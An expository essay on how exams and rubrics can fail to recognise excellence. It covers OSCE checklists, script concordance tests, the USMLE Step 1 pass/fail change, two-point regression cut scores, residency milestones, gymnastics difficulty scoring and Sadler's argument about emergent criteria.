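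Individual examiners also differ in their ratings. In *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence*, four expert physicians gave 36 students overall ratings for history-taking. Three of the physicians gave average ratings between 59% and 61%, and the fourth gave an average of 77%.

### Repairing the checklist

The simplest fix is to choose better items. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about what belongs on a checklist and how much each item should count. It cites a review by Gorter and colleagues of 29 papers on developing these examinations. Only 41% of the papers described how the checklist was drawn up.

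Key-features scoring limits the list to the steps essential to the case. Item weighting keeps a longer list but gives the important items more points. In the chest pain example, the cardiologist did 12 of the 20 checklist items and the trainee did all 20. Suppose five of the items are essential and both candidates do all five. If the essential items are worth four points each and the others one, the cardiologist gets 27 out of 35 and the trainee gets all 35. No choice of weights can put the cardiologist ahead unless some are negative, because the trainee did every item the cardiologist did. Cutting the list to the five essential items removes the reversal but produces a tie at 5 out of 5, so the score still doesn't show who was better.

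Deducting points for irrelevant questions would make it risky for candidates to ask about anything not on the checklist, including something that only a better doctor would think of. Giving credit for quality seems more promising. Homer and colleagues describe checklists that group related actions into a single item, which examiners mark as not done, done or done well. One such item, for an elderly patient, covers the history of falls and the risk of pressure ulcers, and is worth 0, 1 or 4 points. If the chest pain station had five items scored this way, a cardiologist who did all of them well would score 20 and a trainee who merely did them would score 5. This works only if examiners can tell "done" from "done well".

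Johnston and colleagues also tried a version of their checklist that gave half credit for steps a person completed only partly or after a prompt. The most experienced group still averaged 22.4 points out of 36, compared with 27.9 for the next most experienced group. An intermediate mark of this kind gives no credit to a doctor who skips a step altogether.

The evidence on weighting comes mostly from students near the pass mark. Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year OSCE taken by some 250 to 270 medical students, marking each item 0 or 1 instead of weighting it. Eight students (3%) got a different result. Five met the standard only under the simple scoring and three only under the weighted. The eight amount to about 30% of the borderline candidates, if those make up a tenth of the year group, as the researchers assume. Weighting made the scores slightly more reliable (0.69 against 0.68)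 and brought them slightly closer to the examiners' overall grades.

Other researchers have argued that weighting is not worth the effort, because it barely changes reliability or overall pass rates. Homer and colleagues reply, correctly, that those averages hide different decisions about individual students, but those decisions aren't necessarily better. Their comparison also removed partial credit. On items with three levels, the simple scheme gave a point for "done well" and nothing for "done", so some of the eight results may have changed for that reason rather than because of the weights. Nobody in the study was a practising doctor, so it doesn't show whether weighting helps experts.

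Domain ratings replace the list with a few broad qualities. Mahmoud compared them with checklists for 71 final-year students in Riyadh, who each completed three stations. The examiners rated clinical competence, communication, knowledge and empathy, and filled in a checklist for the same consultation. The two totals correlated at 0.86. That may overstate how similar the methods are, because the same examiner supplied both scores, and the students knew that only the checklist would count. Both methods gave some students 100%, so switching to domain ratings doesn't remove the ceiling.

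Mahmoud recommends combining checklists with domain ratings, using the ratings for skills such as empathy that are hard to itemise. A wide gap between the two scores can also prompt examiners to review a result. But broad descriptions don't stop candidates from padding. In *Examiner perceptions of the MRCGP recorded consultation assessment for general practice licensing*, one British examiner complained that "candidates should not be rewarded for turning a 2-minute consult into 10".

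### Scoring by agreement with a panel

Script concordance tests instead give credit for thinking as experienced doctors do. Each question describes an uncertain case and proposes a diagnosis or treatment. It then adds new information, and the candidate rates how much this strengthens or weakens the proposal, typically on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of doctors answers the same questions beforehand. The panel's most popular answer earns one point. Any other answer earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

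If six of ten panel members answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0, a candidate earns 1 point for answering +1, 0.5 for +2, about 0.17 for 0, and nothing for −1 or −2. This scoring is attractive for clinical reasoning, where good doctors often disagree and there may be no single right answer. It also does not reward thoroughness, because candidates cannot earn more points by asking more questions.

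But a candidate whose judgement is better than the majority's loses points. Suppose the new information really is decisive, so that +2 is the best answer. A candidate who recognises this gets half a point, while one who agrees with the majority gets a full point. If no panel member had chosen +2, it would earn nothing. The panel members themselves would average 0.77 in this example, so a candidate who is good at predicting what most doctors would say could outscore the typical expert without knowing more medicine.

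*Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* found only small differences between the scores students got from panels with different levels of experience, and suggests that doctors still in postgraduate training could serve as panel members. Few highly experienced doctors took part, however, which may be why the differences were small. The result is reassuring for testing students, since almost any qualified doctor knows more than they do, but less so for testing a leading specialist, whose best answers may be ones that neither a more nor a less experienced panel would give. When the true diagnosis is known, as it was for the real patients behind the cases that Nendaz and colleagues used, examiners can at least check the candidate's conclusion against it.

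## Deciding whether to measure above the pass mark

Since a licensing exam only has to certify a minimum standard, its examiners may deliberately accept that it measures strong candidates poorly. Under the Rasch model, concentrating the questions near the cut score makes pass-fail decisions more accurate. Suppose an invented exam has 200 questions, all with a difficulty of 0 logits, and a cut score at an ability of 0 logits. The standard error is 0.14 logits at the cut score and 0.33 for a strong candidate at 3 logits. If the examiners replace half the questions with ones of difficulty 3, the standard error becomes 0.18 at both points. Strong candidates are then much easier to tell apart, but for a candidate at 0.2 logits, who is only just good enough to practise, the risk of failing through measurement error rises from about 8% to 14%. The chance that a candidate at −0.2 logits passes rises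 by the same amount.

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps, which most American doctors must pass to get a licence. USMLE's report on a 2019 conference about its scoring describes the test's main design aim as "maximum precision at the pass/fail point". State medical boards need only a pass or fail result. But from its start in 1992, the programme also gave candidates a three-digit score, and its sponsors knew that people might use it for purposes other than licensing.

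The most important of these others were the directors of residency programmes, which train new doctors in a specialty. By 2018 the average applicant was applying to 90 programmes, up from 78 in 2014, and medical schools were replacing grades with pass/fail results. Directors had plenty of other information about applicants, but they trusted it less because it varied so much between schools. *The US Residency Selection Process After the United States Medical Licensing Examination* cites a 2020 survey in which 90% of directors considered the Step 1 score when deciding whom to interview, and 55% had a target score.

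Ranking applicants by licensing scores doesn't necessarily run into a ceiling. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), which still has numeric scores, has plenty of room at the top of its scale. USMLE's *Sample Step2CK passing score report* (2026) gives a pass mark of 218 and a maximum of 300. First-time candidates from accredited American and Canadian schools averaged 250, with a standard deviation of 15. Ranking these candidates is still difficult because most of them score close together, far from the pass mark. USMLE puts the standard error of measurement at about 5 points. If scores follow a normal curve, about 3% of the candidates are within five points of the pass mark, but 26% are within five points of the average. An error of a few points therefore rarely affects anyone's licence, but it can easily reverse the order of two applicants. If one scores 250 and the other 255, there is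 roughly a one-in-four chance that the lower scorer knows more.

Even a perfectly precise score would be only partly relevant. Participants at the 2019 conference agreed that the exam was a valid measure of some competencies but did not predict every aspect of how a doctor practises. *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted by the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2024) found that Step 2 CK scores did not predict how supervisors later rated residents in one paediatric programme. This is weak evidence against the exam, because residents in a single programme have already been selected and their scores may differ too little for a relationship to show.

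### Step 1 becomes pass/fail

Students usually take Step 1 after the foundational part of medical school, long before they apply for residency. Because so much depended on the score, some followed what educators called a "parallel curriculum" of exam preparation. Schools complained that they couldn't change their teaching without putting scores at risk, and that students paid less attention to skills the exam didn't test. The conference report also raised concerns about students' wellbeing and racial differences in scores.

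USMLE considered changing its score reports in 1998 and again in 2007–08, but left them alone both times. It decided to change them after the 2019 conference. According to USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021), it announced the change on 12 February 2020 and set 26 January 2022 as the date when Step 1 would begin reporting only pass or fail. Step 2 CK and Step 3 kept their numeric scores. USMLE (2021) said it made the change to reduce the emphasis on scores for secondary purposes while keeping the exam usable for licensing.

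The new reports give more information to candidates who fail, the group the exam was designed to identify. They show these candidates how far they were from the standard and how they did in each subject area. Candidates who pass see the word "Pass" and, as USMLE explained that September, get no feedback on content.

Pass rates fell immediately. USMLE's *Performance Data* show that 96% of first-time candidates from American and Canadian MD schools passed in 2021 and 93% in 2022, and the rate has stayed between 91% and 93% since. (The 2025 figure leaves out the Canadian schools.) Among first-time candidates from schools in other countries, the rate dropped from 82% to 74%. AMA's *As USMLE Step 1 pass rates dip, take these study tips* attributes the drop to a rise in the pass mark from 194 to 196 at the same time. This probably accounts for only part of it. If Step 1 scores were spread about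 as widely as Step 2 CK scores, two extra points would have raised the MD schools' failure rate from 4% to about 5%, but it rose to 7%. Some students presumably studied less once a high score no longer helped them, although pass rates alone can't show that.

The effect on selection is harder to measure because programme directors changed several things at once. *Matching Into Integrated Plastic Surgery* (Boyd, Lin and Janis, 2025) found that directors in plastic surgery, one of the more competitive specialties, had more trouble telling applicants apart in the 2023–24 round. They gave more weight to letters of recommendation, research, Step 2 CK and "away rotations" (placements at hospitals other than the student's own). *Tipping the Scales* (2025), an analysis of applications in the same specialty, also found that programmes had significantly changed which factors they prioritised.

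*Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* (2026) covers many more fields, using data a Texas project collected from applicants between 2018 and 2024. Step 2 CK scores predicted interviews in every specialty, but honours grades from clinical placements were the strongest predictor in most of them, especially the surgical ones. These are associations, and applicants with honours probably had other strengths too.

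Much of the competition seems to have moved to the next licensing exam. The radiologist Francis Deng, quoted in Radiology Business' *New data show radiology program directors favoring this factor when selecting residents* (2024), said that the change had left a "data void" and that Step 2 CK had become a "key focus of competition". American MD students who won a residency place that year averaged 250 on Step 2 CK, and those in highly competitive specialties averaged more than 255. The gap between these averages is about the standard error in one student's score. When a committee on the move from medical school to residency recommended letting programmes filter applicants by their results, USMLE (2021) objected that this would prolong the overuse of licensing scores.

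### Whether to sort the people who pass

Some medical educators would go further and stop trying to identify the best students. They argue that once a student is competent, teachers should care about how fast the student is improving, and should spend their time on coaching instead of ranking. They also doubt that teachers can rank students fairly. A teacher who claims to know excellence on sight may have watched the student only a few times, and may see it most readily in students who share the teacher's background or interests. A slightly warmer evaluation can then lead to an honours grade, which can lead to a place in a sought-after specialty. The usual signs of excellence, such as test scores and publications, also leave out much of what patients need from a doctor.

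The reply is that residency directors will select applicants anyway, on worse evidence. In 2019, 38,376 people applied for 32,194 first-year residency posts in the United States. Directors without comparable marks still have to decide whom to interview, and will use whatever other evidence they have. Events since 2022 mostly support this reply. Directors turned to another test score and to recommendations, and they still give great weight to honours grades, which the critics have particular reason to distrust. Students from little-known schools may have lost the most, because a high Step 1 score was one of the few ways to compare them directly with students from famous schools. The conference report makes a similar point about doctors trained abroad, many of whom saw the exam as a way to compete fairly.

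But this is an argument for measuring the top well, which a licensing score was never meant to do. In AAMC's *Should USMLE be pass/fail*, the medical educator Andolsek compares selecting residents by USMLE score to "using a mammogram to screen for prostate cancer" and asks why nobody builds a test for selecting residents. Such a test would need many questions that a typical successful applicant has an even chance of answering correctly. Another proposal was to tell programmes only which band an applicant's score fell in, such as the top or bottom quarter. That would stop directors from reading meaning into a five-point difference between two applicants in the same quarter, but a single point would decide which quarter an applicant near a boundary was placed in.

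The critics' case is much stronger when the results aren't used to select anyone. If a school's honours grades only appear on a certificate, they bring very little benefit to justify the risk of favouritism and the lost teaching time.

### A second cut score for excellence

A school that does want to reward excellence has to decide where it begins. British universities commonly give first-class marks from 70%, and this threshold is usually fixed in their regulations. The pass mark gets more care, since medical schools often adjust it to the difficulty of each exam. For an OSCE, a well-established way to do this is borderline regression. It uses two judgements that the examiner makes of each student, a score from the mark scheme and a global rating. Lunn, Harrison and McLachlan (2026), in *Two-point regression standard setting, improving discrimination at both ends*, describe the procedure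 and extend it to excellence:

1. At each station, the examiner scores the student on the mark scheme and also gives a global rating, here 0 for fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for competent and 3 for exemplary.
2. For each station, the school plots every student's score against the rating and fits a straight line.
3. The height of the line at a rating of 1 is the station's cut score for passing. It estimates what a borderline student would score there.
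4. The height of the same line at a higher rating, such as 2.25, is the station's cut score for excellence. This is the new step.
5. The school adds up the stations' cut scores to get the two cut scores for the whole exam.

An invented example with six students shows the calculation, though a real exam needs at least 50 to 70. At a station marked out of 30, the students get ratings of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and scores of 11, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 26. The average rating is 1.5 and the average score is 18.5. Multiplying each student's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average score, then adding the results, gives 27.5. Dividing this by the sum of the squared distances from the average rating (5.5) gives the slope of the line, which is 5. The line passes through the two averages, so the expected score is 11 + 5 × rating. The cut score is therefore 16 for passing, at a rating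 of 1, and 22.25 for excellence, at a rating of 2.25.

With twelve identical stations, the exam is out of 360, and a student needs 192 to pass and 267 to be excellent. The school converts raw scores to its own scale, on which 50% is a pass and 70% a first. Under the usual method, it fixes only the pass mark, so 192 becomes 50%, 360 becomes 100%, and the scores between them are converted linearly. A student with 262 gets 70.8%, a first. Under the two-point method, 267 becomes 70%, and the same student gets 68.7%. The same students pass under both methods because 192 is always converted to 50%.

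Lunn and colleagues applied this retrospectively to ten OSCEs that medical students at one British university had taken over four years. The exams had 145 stations in total, and between 99 and 204 students took each exam.

| Where excellence begins | Raw score needed | Share of students graded excellent | Average global rating of those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 70% after scaling (usual method) | 70.1% | 47.0% | 2.13 |
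| Rating of 2 | 71.8% | 39.4% | 2.15 |
| Rating of 2.25 | 77.2% | 17.2% | 2.28 |
| Rating of 2.5 | 82.3% | 5.0% | 2.44 |
| Rating of 3 | 92.7% | 0.07% | 2.80 |

Under the usual method, nearly half the students got a first-class mark, although their average rating was only a little above "competent". Lunn and colleagues conclude that merely competent students were getting excellent grades. That is probably true of many of them, but an average doesn't show how a student's ratings varied between stations. A student who is exemplary at four stations, competent at nine and borderline at two also averages 2.13, and an examiner who saw only the best four might reasonably call that student excellent.

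In the last row, only one of 1,531 students reached the threshold at a rating of 3, which Lunn and colleagues take as a sign that the threshold is too high. But to reach it, a student has to average the expected score of an exemplary performance across twelve or more stations, so examiners may well have seen a good deal of exemplary work, spread among many students. A school that wanted to recognise brilliance in one area would have to look at scores for individual stations, because the total doesn't show it.

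Lunn and colleagues prefer a threshold of 2.25. They chose it partly by comparing the results with the national share of first-class degrees, which averaged 26.4% between 2010 and 2023 and which they treated as a reasonable maximum. The standard is therefore less independent than it looks, because the examiners' ratings determine who is above a threshold that was itself chosen partly to give a plausible number of firsts. Lunn and colleagues acknowledge that schools could misuse the freedom to choose a threshold, and say that schools should set it before the exam.

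They also report that the excellent students' average rating rises almost perfectly in line with the threshold. This is roughly what one would expect, because a higher threshold keeps only students with higher scores, and the same examiners gave both the scores and the ratings. The study does not show that students above 2.25 later became better doctors than those just below it.

A second cut score, for excellence, also creates many more close decisions than the pass mark. On average, fewer than 4 of about 153 students per exam failed, but roughly a third scored between 71.8% and 82.3%, within about five percentage points of the excellence cut score. The reliability of the exams ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, so a different set of stations would probably have moved a fair number of these students across that cut score.

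The method also depends on scores rising with ratings. In the 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues, the practising physicians had higher global ratings than the trainees but lower checklist scores. If a school fitted a line to such data and it sloped downwards, the cut score for excellence would be below the cut score for passing. Two-point regression can therefore place the excellence boundary better on a sound mark scheme, but it can't correct a scheme that penalises expertise. The university in Lunn and colleagues' study scored broad domains, with descriptions that mention fluency and confidence, which probably helped scores rise with ratings.

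### More than the absence of faults

The cut scores for a pass and a distinction lie on the same scale, so an excellent student is one who has more of whatever earns a pass. This makes little sense for some qualities. Ali, Anakin and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Definition of Distinction in Professionalism*, point out that it may be impossible to tell a very honest student from an honest one. A student who is never late, rude or dishonest has met the minimum standard and cannot do any better on those measures.

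Ali and colleagues work at the University of Otago in New Zealand, whose medical school can recommend students for distinction in professionalism. To find out what teachers had been rewarding, they started with 14,841 end-of-placement reports from 2010 to 2014. In 2,285 of these, the student had been put forward for distinction in both professionalism and the formal assessments. The comments on these students were mostly about their clinical and academic performance. Ali and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which teachers assume that a student who does well in exams must also be outstandingly professional, so they kept only the 130 reports on students who had merely passed the formal assessments but stood out for professionalism.

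Three characteristics emerged from these reports: improving oneself, helping others learn, and teamwork. Ali and colleagues found the same three in short interviews with a few course leaders and in the school's code of conduct. In the code, the school uses "will" for the minimum it expects of every student and "should" for what it hopes for, and all three characteristics appeared in the "should" statements. A student needs them as well as meeting the minimum standard everywhere else.

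This gives examiners something to look for beyond a clean record, and removing the high scorers is an easy check that other schools could copy. But all the evidence came from one school, so agreement between the sources may only show that its teachers and its code share the same values. Ali and colleagues also kept a characteristic only if it appeared in more than five reports. This is a reasonable precaution against one teacher's eccentric taste, but it excludes any quality that only one or two students had ever shown, however much their teachers admired it.

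## Writing a top band that has no fixed upper limit

Examiners who want to leave room for outstanding work often start with the top band, the highest level described in a mark scheme. Exam boards mostly word it in general terms but still set a maximum mark. American residency programmes use a scale whose highest level is above what they expect of a graduate. Gymnastics judges have given a difficulty score since 2006, and it is the only one of the three measures with no maximum. It relies on agreed values for each skill, which essays, proofs and consultations don't have.

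### General wording with a maximum mark

Pearson, which owns the British exam board Edexcel, tells examiners that "there is no ceiling on achievement" in its *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2017) for an international GCSE in English language, which pupils usually take at about sixteen. It also tells them to use all the marks and to give full marks to any answer that matches the scheme, so the instruction is a rule against holding back the top marks. An essay can still get at most 35 marks, 25 for how well it suits its purpose and 10 for punctuation, grammar and spelling, even if it deserves more. Pearson's *General Marking Guidance* for A-level mathematics has the same wording.

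Pearson divides the 25 marks into five levels of five marks each. Writing at Level 4 presents "effective and sustained ideas". At Level 5 the ideas are "compelling and fully developed", and the sentences show "mature control". The grid for another task, a newspaper article, adds "flair". Flair can't be reduced to a checklist, which is an advantage here because candidates can show it in ways that nobody foresaw when writing the scheme.

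Pearson's *Levels Based Mark Schemes* (2018) places an answer in Level 3 if it reaches Level 4 on one assessment objective, Level 3 on another and Level 2 on a third. The examiner then starts from the middle mark of that level and moves up or down. The level's top mark is for answers "as good as can realistically be expected within that level", including some that have features of the level above.

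An essay that far exceeds the description of the highest level still gets 25, because there is no level above it. Exceptional work in one respect also adds little if the rest is ordinary. Suppose the scheme stops at Level 4, and the Level 4 part of the mixed answer is the best the examiner has ever read. The examiner can raise the mark a little within Level 3, but can't treat that part as Level 6 and average it with the others.

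The Royal Veterinary College in London marks written answers from 0 to 10, where 8 is the distinction standard, 9 is "almost perfect" and 10 is "perfect". In a footnote, the college defines perfect as "as perfect as can be expected from an undergraduate student", and ties that expectation to the model answer. This probably makes examiners more willing to give a 10, which they might otherwise save for an answer that nobody could write in an exam. But it also makes the model answer the upper limit. A student who has read a newer study than the model answer's author, and reaches a different conclusion, might even lose marks for it, which would be a score reversal. A single factual error also rules out a 10, however original the rest of the answer is.

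Macinska and Benton (2020), in *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes*, cite earlier studies in which examiners under-used the highest and lowest marks within a level and often left some marks unused. If examiners never award more than 23 out of 25, the real ceiling is 23.

If examiners can't use the marks within a level properly, an exam board could drop them and report only the level. Macinska and Benton tested what this would lose, using essay questions that the exam board OCR set in six subjects between 2013 and 2016. They compared how well the detailed marks and the levels alone correlated with candidates' other results, such as marks on another paper. The detailed marks correlated more strongly in nearly every comparison, but the median difference between the correlations was only 0.03.

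The marks within the top level were less informative. In one A-level subject whose top level had seven marks, their correlation with marks on another paper was 0.09 one year and 0.06 the next, with about 120 candidates each time. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In another A-level subject, the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.29. Correlations are usually low among people of similar ability, so this doesn't prove that examiners choose the top marks arbitrarily, but it gives little reason to expect extra marks in the top band to allow finer distinctions.

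Extra marks at the top can also distort everyone else's marks. *Levels-based mark schemes and marking bias* (Pinot de Moira, 2014) examined A-level English literature questions from 2010 that were marked from 0 to 21. The lowest of the six levels had four marks, the next two had three each, and the top three had four each. If every level covers an equal range of ability, an average essay is equally likely to fall in the third level (7 to 9 marks) or the fourth (10 to 13), so it gets 9.75 marks on average, although the middle of the scale is 10.5. In Pinot de Moira's model, the average mark across all candidates was more than 5% too low.

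The actual marks bunched towards the lower end even more than the model predicted, and Pinot de Moira refers to a reluctance to award marks near the top. The candidates' earlier GCSE results did not show this pattern, so differences among the candidates probably don't explain it. Pinot de Moira calls the model naive because it assumes that examiners choose a level first and then pick a mark within it at random. But the recommendation to make all levels equally wide has no downside, and it is a good reason not to widen only the top band to make room for brilliant work.

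### A level above the one expected

American residency programmes rate their trainees on "milestones", which describe what a doctor can do at each of five levels. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) introduced them in 2013. Most specialties have about 20 subcompetencies, such as airway management or communication with patients, each rated in half-level steps. ACGME's *Internal Medicine Milestones* (2020) make Level 4 the goal for graduation but not a requirement. Level 5 was originally "aspirational". The American Board of Internal Medicine's *Internal Medicine Milestones Project* described it as the competence of an expert or role model, which only a few exceptional residents would show.

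Residents can graduate without reaching Level 4, the second-highest level, so programmes have less reason to inflate their ratings, and many graduates do fall short of it. *Emergency Medicine Milestones Final Ratings Are Often Subpar* (Gorgas, Joldersma and colleagues, 2024) examined the ratings of 2,637 emergency medicine residents a few weeks before the end of their training. Even with the target lowered to 3.5 to allow for the remaining weeks, 39% missed it on at least one subcompetency, and 4% missed it on all 22. With this many graduates below Level 4, the scale is unlikely to have a ceiling effect.

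*Milestones National Report 2024* (Sangha, Kondur and colleagues, 2024) gives national ratings as medians and quartiles, which don't show how many residents reach Level 5. Other evidence suggests that few do. *Longitudinal Reliability of Milestones-Based Learning Trajectories in Family Medicine Residents* followed 3,872 residents until 2019. For learning from one's own practice, three-quarters of the final ratings were at Level 4 or below, so at most a quarter were at Level 4.5 or higher. In *A pilot study of orthopaedic resident self-assessment using a milestones' survey*, 71 residents rated themselves shortly before the milestones system began. None of them, including the 14 in their final year, chose Level 5 on any of the 41 milestones. This suggests that the residents thought the top level was out of reach, though their supervisors might have rated them differently.

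ACGME has since redefined the levels. *Pediatric Endocrinology Milestones 2.0* (Tillotson, Becetti and colleagues, 2023) explains why the original ones were a poor fit for fellows. Fellows are doctors who have finished residency and are training in a narrower field, here children's hormone disorders. The original levels ran from novice to expert, so fellows would rarely, if ever, reach Level 5, and programmes didn't know whether a doctor who had left residency at Level 3 or 4 should start again at Level 1. Many descriptions also had so many parts that trainees who met only some of them were hard to place.

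The original Level 5, the level for experts, had no description for one subcompetency, making decisions about diagnosis and treatment. It had only a note that "current literature does not distinguish between behaviors of proficient and expert practitioners".

In the new version, which paediatric endocrinology adopted in July 2023, the levels cover only the fellowship, and Level 5 means an exceptional fellow. A Level 4 fellow develops and carries out management plans for complex cases. Others identify a Level 5 fellow as a "peer resource" for such plans. This definition is clever because nobody has to write down what makes a plan excellent, and the colleagues who ask for help may have noticed something that no rubric includes. But they may also ask a fellow for help because that fellow is friendly or always on the ward.

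ACGME suggests that 8–10% of fellows should reach Level 5 on a given subcompetency before they graduate. Sangha and colleagues count only 70 final-year fellows in paediatric endocrinology in the country, so six or seven would reach it, and some of them may have hardly any peers in their own programme. A target share also makes the top level depend on rank, because the suggested share would still be 8–10% if every fellow became much better. The redefinition lowered the ceiling too, since the original Level 5 could in principle distinguish the best fellow from an experienced specialist. This was probably a good trade, because a level that almost nobody can reach gives trainees and their teachers little information.

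A usable top level only helps if raters judge each subcompetency separately, and they often don't. In *Analysis of Milestone-based End-of-rotation Evaluations for Ten Residents*, Chemtob, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) analysed 341 evaluations from Stanford's anaesthesiology residency under the original milestones. On average across rotations (placements in different areas of anaesthesia), 51% of evaluations gave the resident the same score on every subcompetency, with a range from 0% to 100%. Counting every evaluation equally raises the average to 61%, because rotations that submitted more evaluations tended to have a higher share with identical scores.

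When raters gave a resident the same score for everything, it matched the resident's year of training about six times in ten. For example, a resident in the second year after medical school got Level 2 throughout. Training in anaesthesiology normally ends after the fourth year, so a rater who treats levels as years will never give a Level 5.

Ten residents in one programme are a small sample, but national ratings, which committees assign by combining many evaluations, show the same habit. Sangha and colleagues report that 36% of final-year residents in anaesthesiology, 33% in surgery and 8% in paediatrics had identical ratings on every subcompetency. Some of these ratings may be accurate, since a resident can reach Level 4 in everything by graduation. The new version doesn't seem to have changed the overall rate. However well ACGME words Level 5, identical ratings can't show that a resident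 is superb at one thing and ordinary at the rest.

### A score with no maximum

Until 2006, judges gave each gymnastics routine a start value of up to 10.0, depending on its content, and took off marks for faults. Once a routine was hard enough to start from 10.0, making it harder could only lose marks. At the 2004 Olympics, judges gave the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young a start value that was 0.1 too low, and Yang might otherwise have won gold. After the resulting dispute, the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) split the score in two. One panel of judges now adds up a difficulty score, which has no maximum. Another starts from 10 and deducts for faults such as bent knees, steps on landing and falls.

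FIG's rule book gives each element, such as a particular somersault, a letter and a value. An A element is worth 0.1, a B element 0.2, and so on. In women's gymnastics, the eight most valuable elements in a routine count towards the difficulty score, except on the vault, where each vault has a single value. A gymnast can also earn up to 2.0 for including the required types of element, and a bonus for difficult combinations. In an invented floor routine, the eight elements are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a total of 3.8. With 2.0 for the requirements and 0.3 for combinations, the difficulty score is 6.1. If the other panel deducts 1.4 for faults, the execution score is 8.6 and the final score is 14.7.

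At any given time this score has a practical maximum, because only eight elements count and the list contains a limited number of hard ones. The score is still open-ended because new elements can be added to the list. A gymnast who invents an element submits it before a competition, a committee gives it a value, and it enters the rule book if the gymnast performs it successfully.

An open-ended difficulty score works in gymnastics because judges can recognise and count the elements within seconds, and because each element has an agreed value before anyone competes. Difficulty is also part of what gymnasts are trying to show, which isn't true of candidates in many examinations. For example, a difficulty score would have favoured a proof that used more advanced methods over Boreico's short one.

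The new scoring encouraged gymnasts to attempt harder elements even if they performed them less cleanly. Replacing an element worth 0.4 with one worth 0.7 adds 0.3 to the score. The deduction for a fall was initially 0.8, so the harder element raised the average score if it increased the risk of falling by less than 37.5 percentage points, assuming it still got credit after a fall and was otherwise just as clean. FIG later raised the deduction to a full point, which lowered that threshold to 30 percentage points. Gymnastics had been getting harder for decades before 2006, so the scoring isn't the only reason for today's routines, but it removed the point beyond which added difficulty no longer raised the score.

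Simone Biles fell on two of the four apparatus at the 2018 world championships and still won the all-around title by 1.693 points. This could mean that the deductions for mistakes are too small, or that the scores finally reflected how far ahead of the field she was. Critics of the system also complain that artistry has suffered, which would be unsurprising because artistry counts toward the part of the score that is still capped at 10.

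An uncapped score also depends on the people who set the values. In 2019 Biles submitted a balance beam dismount with two somersaults and two twists. FIG valued it at 0.8, which Biles and the American federation thought too low. FIG defended the decision partly by citing the risk of injury, which may have been sensible but meant that the value no longer measured difficulty alone. No other gymnast was performing the dismount in competition, so the committee had little to compare it with. The same problem would arise in any field where the best performer does something new and others have to decide what it is worth.

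### Drafting the top band

Most examiners will have to work with a description and a maximum mark, and the easiest description to write is a string of superlatives. In Pearson's grid for the content of the newspaper article, candidates show "sound awareness" at Level 3, "good appreciation" at Level 4 and "strong insight" at Level 5. Wording this general fits almost any question. The article was supposed to be about teenage behaviour, but Level 2 mentions awareness of "what was enjoyable", presumably a leftover from an earlier paper.

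Superlatives leave examiners to supply the standard themselves. One may give the top band to any fluent essay, while another gives it only to candidates who might become novelists. One sign of this is that two examiners who mark the same scripts agree well in the middle of the scale but not at the top. If one examiner were simply harsher, they would differ at every level. Another sign is that an examiner never gives the top mark. Replacing the adjective with something the examiner can observe helps. For the chest pain consultation, "outstanding reasoning" could become "recognises what is unusual about this patient and changes the plan to suit". The doctor can still do this in any way that works.

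Writers who distrust adjectives tend to define the top band by how much content an answer includes. The same Pearson grid goes from "a reasonable number" of relevant points to "a good number" and then "a wide range". Examiners can apply such a band more consistently, but candidates soon learn to write more, and the band can repeat the mistake of clinical checklists that reward thoroughness. If answers in the top band differ from those just below it mainly in length, that is a warning sign. A better check is to have a few acknowledged experts sit the exam and mix their answers in with the candidates'. If the experts miss the top band because they left out points they considered irrelevant, the description is probably at fault. Gymnastics partly solves this problem by counting only the best eight elements, so padding a routine gains nothing. An exam board could likewise tell candidates that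 only their three best arguments will count.

Many boards also publish exemplars, which are real answers with a commentary on why they got their marks. These can convey a standard that a sentence can't, and are probably the best remedy for vague wording. But teachers coach pupils to imitate them, and examiners may start to reward the resemblance. The Royal Veterinary College's scheme partly builds this in by tying a perfect mark to the model answer. The warning sign is that top-band answers grow more alike each year, sharing a structure and even an opening, while good answers in another style get lower marks or cause disagreement among examiners.

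A board can reduce the risk by choosing several exemplars that are good for different reasons, including at least one that breaks the usual form, and replacing them regularly. The board's commentary should describe what each answer achieves and avoid praising its layout. Pearson tells its examiners to watch for unusual responses that the evidence justifies, but they can only act on that advice if the rules let them credit qualities the scheme doesn't list.

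## Letting an examiner's overall judgement overrule the rubric

Some outstanding work will be good in a way that the top band doesn't describe, however carefully examiners draft it. Sadler argues that this is inevitable when criteria are fixed in advance, at least for work such as essays, designs and consultations, which can be good in many different ways. The argument doesn't apply to a technical task whose solution only has to be correct, efficient and robust.

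Any rubric is a sample from a larger pool of possible criteria. Published lists for marking essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler's *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989) collects more than 50 from such lists and could have included more. Examiners choose their sample with care but still leave out most of the pool. Some works will therefore excel in a way the rubric doesn't cover, and the examiner will notice this only when reading them. Sadler calls a criterion discovered this way "emergent".

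Adding criteria to the rubric would help less than one might expect. Criteria that look separate on paper often overlap in marking, and the quality of a work can depend on how they combine. A bold argument, for instance, may be a virtue only if the evidence for it is strong. Six criteria already form 15 pairs, any of which might matter. Examiners also recognise some qualities that they can't put into words, so nobody can add these to a rubric.

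Fairness makes it hard to add a criterion the rubric omitted. Telling students the criteria in advance implies a promise to use only those, and Sadler observes that such schemes almost never include a clause allowing exceptions. An examiner who follows the rules has to ignore an emergent criterion, even if it is what makes the work outstanding.

Sadler based these observations partly on conversations with academics in many fields, which can't show how often the problem occurs. But examiners can check their own rubric with Sadler's two-part test. They look first for works that are undoubtedly outstanding but don't excel on every criterion, and then for works that are strong on every criterion but not good. If they can't find any, they try to write some or adapt existing works. The rubric passes only if they come up with neither kind.

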